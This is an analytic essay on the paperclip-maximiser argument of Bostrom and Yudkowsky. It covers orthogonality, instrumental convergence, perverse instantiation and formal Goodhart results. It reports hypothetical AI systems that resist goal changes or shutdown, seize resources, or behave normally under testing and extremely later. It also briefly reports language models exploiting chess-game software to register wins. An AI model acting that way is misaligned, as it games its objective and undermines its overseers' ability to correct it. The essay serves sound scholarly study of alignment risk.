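# The maximiser argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky: would a sufficiently capable optimiser exploit any objective it is given?

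## The argument and the words it uses

The maximiser argument is about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that a powerful enough AI pursuing a fixed goal will find ways to meet it that score very well but that nobody wanted, and that the danger grows as the AI becomes more capable. The usual example is a machine that makes paperclips.

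The paperclip example appeared in print in 2003, in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which discusses what goals to give a superintelligence. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and wrote that it could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. In his example, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine's top goal becomes making paperclips. It turns first the whole earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists every attempt to change its goal. A machine that judges every option by how many paperclips will result would reject a new goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it pursued something else.

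The maximiser would harm people without hating them, because they matter to its objective only as raw material or as an obstacle. Yudkowsky writes in *Paperclip maximizer* that "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". In a list of theses that the economist Bryan Caplan answered on Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky says that leaving people alive means going without the paperclips that their atoms could have become.

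Bostrom's 2003 paper is much less gloomy than its famous paperclip passage. He suggests that people could ask a superintelligence to help them work out what they really meant by a request, and he ends by recommending that humanity build one, with great care, as soon as possible. He also describes a subtler failure, a "false utopia" that looks desirable today but permanently lacks things essential to human flourishing.

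### Objective, proxy, optimiser, maximiser

Suppose a city council wants cleaner streets and gives the job to a machine. Cleanliness is hard to measure, so the council scores the machine on the percentage fall in residents' complaints about litter. The machine can choose from five strategies. All the numbers are invented.

| Strategy | Expected fall in complaints (%) | Worth to the council |
|---|---|---|
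| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Put more bins in the parks | 30 | 30 |
| Sweep every street daily | 55 | 60 |
| Make the complaint form forty pages long | 80 | −10 |
| Disconnect the complaints line | 90 | −40 |

An *objective* is the rule that assigns scores to outcomes or actions, whether people write it by hand or a system learns it from data. Here it is the fall in complaints. This objective is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for what the council wants and matches it only in part. The match is good for the first three strategies, which rank in the same order in both columns. The columns no longer match for the long form and the dead telephone line.

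An *optimiser* is a process that searches among possible strategies for ones that score highly. Natural selection is an optimiser in this loose sense, so an optimiser need not be a mind or even a machine. A *maximiser* is an agent that always takes the available option with the highest expected score on one fixed objective. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If disconnecting the line has a nine in ten chance of ending all complaints (a score of 100) and a one in ten chance of changing nothing because the council restores the line at once (a score of 0), its expected score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. The forty-page form is certain to score 80, so a maximiser disconnects the line.

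A maximiser does not have to be clever. Yudkowsky allows for a "bounded" maximiser, which only has to prefer the higher-scoring of the actions whose consequences it has evaluated. If the council's machine never considers tampering with the complaints system, it will sweep the streets every day. With a better search and the same objective, it will cut off the telephone. How widely a machine searches is therefore separate from the rule it uses to choose among the options it finds. A *satisficer*, for instance, accepts any option that scores above a set threshold. With a threshold of 50 it might settle on sweeping, but its rule would equally allow the forty-page form. When people in this debate speak of a more capable AI, they mostly mean one with a better search and more power to carry out what it finds. Whether such an AI must also choose like a maximiser is probably the most disputed question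 in the argument.

*Perverse instantiation* is Bostrom's term for meeting a stated goal in a way that defeats the intention behind it. Yudkowsky uses *edge instantiation* for the tendency of the top-scoring option to be a strange, extreme version of what was requested.

### From genies to superintelligence

The worry is much older than computers. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and it does, including his food. Genies in fiction also grant wishes in ways the wisher didn't intend. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, traces the application to intelligent machines back at least to 1947 and *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson's story about robots that protect people so thoroughly that life is no longer worth living. One participant in the group pointed out that fictional genies twist a wish on purpose, often to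 teach the wisher a lesson, whereas the machine in the argument pursues exactly the goal it has and, as a side effect, violates goals nobody mentioned.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed at first. In December 1998, Bostrom wrote on the Extropians mailing list that he was not at all certain that being superintelligent implied being moral. He proposed building strong moral drives into such machines, along with a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted to program an AI to look for correct answers, including in ethics, and to leave the moral obligations to it. Yet his objection to Bostrom's plan resembles the later argument. He asked whether anyone knew all the logical consequences of placing a large value on human survival. He suggested that a machine with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for unimaginable stretches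 of time and forbid them even to relieve their own boredom.

At that stage, Yudkowsky thought that fixed values were dangerous and that intelligence would remove the danger. He later gave up the second belief. In *Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2004 message to another mailing list, SL4, he counted the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences among his past mistakes.

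Several of the standard examples date from the years between. In an exchange with John Marlow (2001), Yudkowsky referred people to a glossary entry on the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", in which a machine turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle a mathematical conjecture. He mentioned paperclips on the Extropians list in March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden. Bostrom may have written the paper well before the conference, so it is not clear who thought of the example first. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant it to illustrate a different failure from Bostrom's, in which an AI ends up with a goal that nobody tried to give it. Both men were thinking about accidents. That May, Yudkowsky (2003) told the computer scientist Bill Hibbard: "There are few people who want to destroy the world on purpose." The scary part, he said,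 was someone getting the definitions wrong.

An exchange from the following February shows how the idea had hardened. Keith Henson, a fellow member of SL4, suggested that a paperclip machine might start to think about what paperclips are for, then switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, and finally reconsider whether papers should be fastened together at all. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Ethics was In defense of physics*, replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was imagining an agent that cares about the purpose behind its goal, while Yudkowsky had in mind one whose goal serves no further purpose.

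He later removed the agent from the argument. His essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an "Outcome Pump", an imaginary device that makes a chosen future likely by resetting time whenever some other future occurs. The device has no intelligence and no attitude to its user. It has a regret button, and it avoids any future in which the user presses it. In one version of the story, a burning beam falls on the user before he can reach the button, and this future scores very well because he never presses it.

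Bostrom (2012) laid the philosophical groundwork in *The Superintelligent Will* with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a highly intelligent agent may pursue something absurd. He admits some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that it does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence whichever goal one likes. He does think that simple goals, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, would be easier to build in than anything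 resembling human values. Yudkowsky's version of the thesis adds that AIs are not "automatically nice". Caplan, in his reply on Econlib, agreed with that point but found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

The same paper contains a second thesis, *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will have reason to pursue them. An agent that stays in existence can keep working towards its goal, and an agent that keeps its present goal is more likely to achieve it. Acquiring matter and energy is also useful for almost any goal, so an agent with a goal as harmless as making paperclips can come into conflict with people who need the same resources.

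Both theses went into *Superintelligence* (2014), whose eighth chapter has a section on what Bostrom calls malignant failure modes. *Superintelligence 12* summarises a malignant failure as one that involves human extinction, and so leaves no chance of a second try. Such a failure also presupposes a great deal of success, since most faulty machines fail to do much. Bostrom illustrates perverse instantiation with an AI whose goal is to make people smile. It could try to make them happy, or it could intervene directly on their facial muscles or brain chemistry, which would achieve the goal more reliably. Bostrom grants the objection that such an intelligent machine would know what its makers meant, but replies that its goal would still be to make people smile.

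Versions of the argument are still in use. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay published on the institute's website in February 2025 and on the forum LessWrong that August, repeats that any given goal is unlikely to be safe to delegate to a sufficiently powerful optimiser. It compares such an optimiser to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it to win, not out of hostility towards its opponent. MIRI's research leadership estimates that the chance of human extinction is above 90 per cent if governments do nothing to halt the development of such systems.

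MIRI now regards a badly chosen goal as the lesser difficulty, arguing that developers do not know how to put any particular goal into an AI at all. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the same argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they compare training with evolution, which selected people who found energy-rich food. This produced people who like sweetness and now manufacture sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it. Likewise, an AI trained to win human approval might come to favour drugging people so that they express happiness, or might prefer something as remote from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. Here too, the AI would not need malice to cause harm. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that most people wish orangutans well, yet people destroy orangutan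 habitat because they want the land.

### The seven premises

The argument seems to require the following steps, though neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky lays them out in quite this way, and each might want to rephrase some of them.

Premise 1 (gap): The stated objective differs from what its makers want.

Premise 2 (extremes): The strategy that scores highest on it tends to be extreme, more so as more strategies come within reach.

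Premise 3 (severity): The result is disastrous by the makers' lights, not just slightly worse than they hoped.

Premise 4 (indifference): Knowing what its makers meant does not by itself move the agent to do it.

Premise 5 (patches): Prohibitions and modest targets do not reliably remove the problem.

Premise 6 (maximiser): A sufficiently capable AI will act as a maximiser of some fixed objective.

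Premise 7 (source): What the AI pursues is the objective its makers gave it, or something no closer to what they wanted.

The conclusion is that a sufficiently capable AI, built by anything like present methods, will cause an outcome its makers would regard as a disaster, and that the danger grows with the AI's capability.

The gap, extremes and severity premises concern what happens when a maximiser with wide powers has an imperfect objective. The indifference and patches premises deny that the machine will solve the problem by seeing what people meant and doing it, or that its makers will solve it by adding a few sensible restrictions. These five premises apply to actual machines only if the maximiser and source premises also hold. The orthogonality thesis supports premise 4 (indifference), but it cannot establish premise 7 (source), because it concerns which combinations of intelligence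 and goal are possible and leaves open which ones training will produce. Calling the AI "sufficiently capable" also assumes that it has the means to carry out the strategy it picks. Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would be unrivalled and able to defeat any attempt to stop it. People who doubt that can reject the conclusion without disputing any of the seven premises.

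Critics tend to go after one or two premises and leave the others alone.

- Premise 1 (gap): Hibbard had proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness and then take it as their basic value. Yudkowsky objected that the problem with this was general to such methods of learning, and Hibbard (2006) answered that he was "not demonstrating a general problem".
- Premise 2 (extremes): outright denials are rare here, and most of the dispute is over how inaccurate a proxy must be before a hard search on it goes badly wrong.
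- Premise 3 (severity): the economist Joshua Gans, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), models a paperclip AI that may hold back from developing more powerful systems, because it would face the same problem in controlling them that people face in controlling it.
- Premise 4 (indifference): Richard Loosemore, Steve Petersen, and Vincent Müller with Michael Cannon have each argued, in different ways, that an agent intelligent enough to be so dangerous would also be able to question an absurd goal.
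- Premise 5 (patches): a participant in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion proposed the goal of making ten paperclips and then doing nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world, and maintained that it has no perverse instantiation.
- Premise 6 (maximiser): Holden Karnofsky, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, asked why a computer able to predict the results of different actions could not simply report them. Jaan Tallinn replied that working out the answer might itself be dangerous, if the machine took over the planet's resources to do it. Rohin Shah denies that high capability implies the pursuit of a single goal in the first place.
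- Premise 7 (source): Alex Turner and Quintin Pope dispute the usual picture of how training shapes what an AI pursues. On the other side, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* is a recent defence of the premise, on the grounds that good behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is harder to classify. In a passage that *Superintelligence 12* reproduces, he says that goals are extraneous to intelligence and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". This is close to the orthogonality thesis, but Pinker draws the opposite conclusion from it, asking why an intelligent machine would want to take over the world. Bostrom's answer is instrumental convergence, which requires only that the machine have a goal that power would serve, not that it want power for its own sake. Pinker's objection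 therefore bears mainly on premise 3 (severity), and it does not refute instrumental convergence, because it ignores the possibility that a machine would seek power as a means.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People cite the paperclip story in support of claims of very different strength, which is part of the trouble with it. The weakest claim is that some objectives have bad optima, where an optimum is the strategy that scores highest. A single example is enough to prove this, such as the paperclip machine or the council's complaints score, and hardly anybody disagrees.

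The claim that every objective anyone could now write has a bad optimum is far stronger. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* makes it about the Outcome Pump, saying "No wish is safe." MIRI's reason is that developers are not superhuman and cannot predict which strategies a much more capable system will think of. That is a good reason to distrust any particular objective, but it does not prove that a disastrous strategy always exists. Taken literally, the claim is false, since an objective that gives the maximum score for switching off at once has a harmless optimum. The claim must therefore be restricted to objectives that would get a machine to do something useful. In that form it may well be true, but the evidence for it consists largely of proposals that looked safe until somebody found a flaw, and the next proposal might not have one.

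Even if an objective has a bad optimum, real AI systems may not reach it. A system might search too narrowly to find it, lack the means to bring it about, or choose by some rule other than maximising. Conversely, a system could do great harm even if its makers had written an objective with no bad optimum, because training might have left it pursuing something else. This is now MIRI's main fear. Any conclusion about what real systems will do therefore depends on premise 6 (maximiser) and premise 7 (source). Those premises are claims about the machines people build, so thought experiments can make them more or less plausible, but only the behaviour of such machines can confirm them.

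## Why the highest-scoring strategy tends to be an extreme one

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1 (gap), that the stated objective differs from what its makers want. Careless drafting is only one cause. An optimiser needs a rule that scores every case it might meet, but people's wishes are vague, depend on the situation and leave unusual cases undecided. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot fully translate such wishes into a mathematical function. It adds that people disagree about what is truthful or ethical, and that even one person's choices are often too inconsistent to fit any single function. If so, the objective has no exact target to match.

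Developers can avoid writing an objective by hand by training a system to predict which results people will approve of. The learned objective is still an estimate from a limited number of judgements, so it has errors too. Watching what people do instead of asking them does not remove the difficulty. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that nobody can work out an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour alone.

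School grades and profit figures are useful even though they only partly match what people care about. Premise 2 (extremes) is meant to explain why a gap between an objective and what people want, which does little harm in ordinary use, becomes serious when a powerful optimiser pursues that objective.

### Hibbard's smiling faces

In 2001, Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness from human faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence with the result of this learning as its basic value would end up covering the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that it would not mistake a molecular picture for a happy person.

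Yudkowsky gave two answers in *Magical Categories* (2008), one of which is about learning. Suppose a machine trains on pictures of smiles, labelled positive, and pictures of frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. None of the pictures shows a molecular smiley face, so the labels are perfectly consistent with a concept of "smile" whether or not it includes such faces. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways of dividing them into smiles and non-smiles. Any realistic set of examples leaves an enormous number of those divisions open. The machine's choice among them depends on how it generalises, which may differ from how its makers would.

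The count shows only that a learner could learn the wrong concept. Every learner that works at all is biased towards some concepts, and a good one might well be biased towards the concept Hibbard had in mind.

Yudkowsky's other answer to Hibbard assumes that the recogniser is perfect. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it has advanced technology of its own, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies. The recogniser would correctly identify each of these as a smiling human face. The objective fails because it counts smiles and leaves out everything else that people value about them.

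The tiny faces in Yudkowsky's original reply are the standard example of edge instantiation. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an article on a website that set out many of his ideas, explains why the faces are so small. The objective rewards the number of faces, whatever their size. A face half as wide, half as tall and half as deep needs an eighth of the material, so the same material makes eight times as many. A machine that maximises the number of faces will therefore shrink them until they can get no smaller and still count.

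The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that an optimiser whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Arbital gives the example of a machine that reduces human freedom to zero in the process of maximising human safety.

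The word "often" matters. If the colour of the smiling faces has no effect on how many the machine can make, the machine has no reason to choose an extreme colour. The variable has to compete with the score for something, such as material, time or control over events. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says of Russell's remark that it "is not immediately obvious that this is true", and suggests that it depends on how unusual a result the machine is trying to reach. The post imagines an AI that makes widgets and has five policies to choose from:

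| Policy | Widgets |
|---|---|
| Build them in the conventional way | 10 |
| Build them efficiently | 15 |
| Invent new ways of building them | 30 |
| Dominate the world's widget industry | 10,000 |
| Take over the world and devote the universe to widgets | 10^60 |

The AI takes over the world if it wants as many widgets as possible, but seems to have much less reason to if it wants exactly 15. The post goes on to question even that, an issue that falls under premise 5 (patches). The table also illustrates the second half of premise 2, that the winning strategy gets more extreme as more strategies come within reach. A maximiser that can carry out only the first three policies just finds inventive ways to manufacture widgets.

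### Why this is worse than ambiguity

A machine searching for the highest score picks an odd meaning of "smile" because that meaning scores highest. Arbital rejects the explanation that the word is vague and the machine happened to pick the wrong meaning. If ambiguity were the only problem, the machine would pick odd meanings only as often as they occur.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a language model can give three answers to a question. Each answer's score combines its acceptability (weight 0.6) with an irrelevant feature (weight 0.4). The third answer is rare and has a lot of the irrelevant feature.

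| Answer | Chance of appearing | Acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across randomly drawn answers, the score has a correlation of about 0.88 with acceptability, so it looks like an excellent proxy. But a maximiser gives the bad third answer every time, while a model that answers at random gives it one time in fifty.

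If the model draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, average acceptability first rises and then falls as the number of draws increases. With a single draw, the average is 0.74. With five, it rises to 0.84, because the draws nearly always include the first answer and seldom include the third. With a hundred, the third answer appears 87 per cent of the time and is always chosen when it appears, so the average falls to 0.47. Someone who tested the system with up to five draws would conclude, on good evidence, that the score was sound and that more searching improved the answers.

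Arbital calls this the context change problem. An AI may have only normal-looking strategies while people test it, and acquire the extreme ones later. Two results in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) show the same pattern. The first is that, in the paper's model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy does worse than one acting on no information about what people want, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of that information. The second, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, is that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, any amount of information, however small, is enough for some proxy to be helpful, provided the information can distinguish better policies from worse ones at all.

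### A model with four attributes

Somebody chose the options in these examples to make a point. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when the pattern must occur. In their model, a state of the world consists of a number of *attributes*, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so a gain in one attribute eventually requires a loss in another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. People give a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

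Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true value is A + B + C + D, and the limit on resources is that the squares of the four attributes add up to at most 100. The designers leave out diversity and well-being, which are hard to measure, and tell the system to maximise A + B. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts out with plenty of diversity and well-being. The system might then take the following path:

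| A, B, C, D | Proxy (A + B) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For more than half the way, the proxy rises from 2 to 10 while the true value rises from 16 to 20, its maximum. After that, the proxy continues to rise but the true value falls. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by about 0.14 and lowering the true value by nearly 1.9.

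The reason is sensitivity, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's term for roughly how much value people gain from each unit of resources put into an attribute. Because the resource limit uses squared levels, the sensitivity of an attribute at level *s* is 1/(2*s*). At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so people gain a lot when resources move from diversity to revenue. At 5, 5, 5, 5 all four sensitivities are 1/10, and further transfers don't help. By 7, 7, 1, 1 sensitivity is 1/14 for revenue and 1/2 for diversity, but the system keeps transferring resources in the same direction because diversity is not in its objective.

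Theorem 1 in the paper makes Russell's remark precise. If the proxy is continuous and increases with every attribute it includes, then whenever the process settles at a state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise its score, so the process would not have settled.

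As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, this does not yet show that the final state is bad. Suppose the designers leave out only well-being and maximise A + B + C. A, B and C each end at 5.77, and well-being falls to its minimum of 0, as the theorem requires. The true value is then 17.3, so by the designers' own measure the site is better than when it started.

Theorem 2 establishes when the loss is certain and how large it can become. For any level of true value, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings the true value down to that level or below it if one of the omitted attributes has a low enough floor. This holds for every incomplete proxy of the kind in Theorem 1 if and only if, for any level of value, the states that are both possible and worth at least that much form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. In other words, a large enough change in any direction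 must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

Maximising one attribute can leave the true value unchanged. Suppose the true value is A + B, neither attribute has a floor, and the resource limit is A + B ≤ 100. A robot that maximises A can raise it forever by lowering B by the same amount, and the true value stays at 100. The set of acceptable states is an unbounded strip. Harm is certain only if the exchange gets worse as it continues, because people care less about each further unit of an attribute or because each further unit takes more resources to produce. That seems true of most things people value. For example, someone with no food and a great deal of money would pay a lot for dinner.

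The loss can be unlimited only if the other requirement, a low enough floor, is also met. In the four-attribute example the floor is zero, and the true value cannot fall below 10 under any proxy that rises with each attribute it mentions. Whether real-world floors are much lower is discussed under premise 3 (severity). The model also assumes that the robot pushes its proxy to the limit and that more of a proxy attribute always scores higher, so it does not cover an objective that a moderate amount would fully satisfy.

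### When a high score is mostly error

Another route to premise 2 needs no assumption about resources. Suppose each strategy's score is its true value plus an error:

score = value + error

Choosing the strategy with the highest score favours strategies with a high value, but also those whose score has a large positive error. The question is which effect dominates as the selection gets stricter.

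In the simplest case, value and error are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because the two have the same distribution, each accounts for half the score on average. A strategy that scores 2 therefore has an expected value of 1, and one that scores 6 has an expected value of 3. Anyone who believed the scores would be disappointed, but picking the highest would still be their best choice.

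The result changes if very large errors are more common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an extreme result falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. Human height is light-tailed, and nobody is three times as tall as the average. Returns on financial markets are heavy-tailed, so the gain or loss on a single day can exceed that of months of ordinary trading.

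Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved two results, both of which assume that value and error are independent. If the tail of the error is light enough and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit as selection gets stricter. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of the value is sufficiently lighter, the expected value eventually returns to the average over all strategies, so selecting by score gains nothing. This happens because an extremely high score is then far more likely to come from a large error than from high value. (The exact requirement on the error is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.)

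The table below compares the two cases. The value is standard normal in both columns, so its average is 0. In the heavy-tailed column, the probability that the error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*² when *x* is at least 1.

| Strategies with a score above | Average value, normal error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With heavy tails, mild selection helps but severe selection loses the benefit, much as in the example of the three answers. The phrase "catastrophic Goodhart" is too strong for this theorem, though, because in the limit the chosen strategy is no better than one picked at random, and that is catastrophic only if a random strategy would be.

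Light tails are not enough for safety if value and error are dependent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value is standard normal, and error is normal for strategies of middling value (between −1 and 1) and zero for all others. Both have light tails, and the error averages zero at each level of value. But only the middling strategies can have an error that raises their score, so they get the highest scores, and the expected value again falls back to 0. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice. They also examined two learned objectives for language models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, so the heavy-tailed case may not describe such systems.

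El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, where pushing the measure further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong law, where it does damage. Which one applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to cases where the goal and the discrepancy are not independent, and add a benign form, in which optimising the measure remains worthwhile.

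Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell in advance at what point more optimisation will start to do harm. To know which form applies, a developer would have to know the tail of the discrepancy, which would require the exact statement of the true goal that they could not write in the first place. This seems right. Maier and colleagues also call the strong form a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This claim is less secure, because many small independent errors tend to add up to something close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, so having many dimensions could equally well make the tail lighter. The argument works only if the errors are large or correlated. An optimiser that looks for such errors may well find them, but the number of dimensions alone doesn't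 establish that they exist.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in the context of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities rely on them for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded Goodhart's law, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in the form most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce this effect.

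*Regressional* Goodhart is the statistical effect of choosing by an imperfect measure. Picking the highest score selects for error as well as value, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. This happens whenever the measure is inexact, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it. Their model uses normal errors, as in the half-the-score case, and there the harm is slight. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest form to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for it. The results on heavy tails show that whether the problem is this mild depends on the kind of noise.

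In *extremal* Goodhart, the search reaches cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Height helps in basketball over the ordinary range, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. The relationship may have been only an approximation that worked for the cases people had seen, or different rules may apply beyond some boundary. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart to the step from interpolation, which estimates between known cases, to extrapolation beyond them. Extremal Goodhart can set in suddenly and is harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart. The molecular smiley faces are an example, as is the four-attribute case, in which the proxy tracks the true value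 up to a point and then moves in the opposite direction.

*Causal* Goodhart arises when acting on the world breaks the link between measure and goal. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. When the city council's machine disconnects the complaints line, it reduces complaints without removing any litter. The link can also break less blatantly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) suggests that good answers to a question may tend to be long because they are informative. A system that learns to favour length will produce longer answers that are no better.

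*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. With AI, the other agent could be the system itself, if it has acquired a different goal and scores well to serve that goal. Premise 7 concerns this possibility (source).

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the classification's adversarial category is too broad to be of much use and that regressional effects don't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is useful for premise 2. The regressional effect occurs almost everywhere, but in its ordinary form it leaves the top-scoring strategy as the best bet. The extremal and causal effects are the ones that can turn a higher score into a worse result, and they do not follow merely from a proxy being imperfect.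 An argument from "every proxy is inexact" to "every proxy fails under pressure" therefore needs a separate reason to expect these rarer, more serious effects.

### Where the premise fails

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the dangers of AI seriously, says that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always lower performance on the true target. The results depend on the measure, the choices available and the environment.

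If the objective covers everything people care about, the search can't raise its score by sacrificing something the objective leaves out. Arbital lists this "full coverage" as one of the few ways out, and says the problem would disappear if human values were simple enough for someone to write down in full. Coverage may matter more than precision. Suppose the designers of the recommendation site include all four attributes but give revenue and engagement double weight, so that the proxy is 2A + 2B + C + D. The system ends with A and B at about 6.3 and C and D at about 3.2, for a true value of 19.0 out of a possible 20. Leaving out two attributes reduced the true value to 14.1. Very lopsided weights are nearly as bad as an omission. If revenue and engagement count ten times as much as the others, the true value is 15.5, slightly less than at the start.

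The premise also fails for some kinds of error, such as normally distributed errors that are independent of value. With such errors, the chosen strategy keeps getting better without limit as the search expands, even though its score always overstates its value.

A narrow set of options is another safeguard. A chess program that can only choose legal moves will never win by tampering with the board, however hard it searches. This protection disappears if the limits are removed. Maier and colleagues cite tests in which language models, told to beat a chess engine, registered wins by exploiting flaws in the software that ran the game. Nobody can draw up a short list of permitted actions for a system that is supposed to act freely in the world.

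Finally, people can revise the objective as things change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, if the robot does not waste resources, maximising a proxy of the attributes with the highest sensitivities increases the true value as long as the world stays close to its current state. In the four-attribute example, the designers could let the system maximise A + B from 1, 1, 7, 7 and stop it at 5, 5, 5, 5, when all the sensitivities are equal. If the robot could also hold every omitted attribute steady between revisions, the designers could steer it from any starting point to the best possible state. If the robot may waste resources, there is no guarantee. It might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe policy is to switch it off at once.

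For people to revise the robot's objective, the robot must also change the world slowly enough for them to react, and must not interfere when they give it a new objective. A maximiser would have the same reason to interfere as Bostrom's paperclip machine.

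## Whether a slightly wrong objective leads to disaster

When the council's machine disconnects the complaints line, the residents are annoyed and somebody has to reconnect it. Premise 3 (severity) is that a far more capable machine with an equally imperfect objective would cause a disaster. This doesn't follow from premise 2 (extremes), because an extreme result can be tolerable. For example, the recommendation site that ignored well-being and maximised its other three attributes ended up better than it started. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect something much worse for two separate reasons. First, human values may be so intricate that a future missing just one part of them would be worthless. Second, an agent with almost any open-ended goal has a use for the things people need to live.

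### A future without boredom

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky argues that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He imagines a man using a device called the Outcome Pump to get his mother out of a burning building. The device does not understand English, so the man gives it her photograph and tells it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from an upstairs window and breaks her neck. A rule that she must live would still leave out her health and her state of mind, and it would not settle whether saving her is worth the life of the family dog.

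He means that any complete description of what people value would be long. In May 2024 he added a note explaining that the essay is about the length of that description, not about whether a machine could understand or predict human values.

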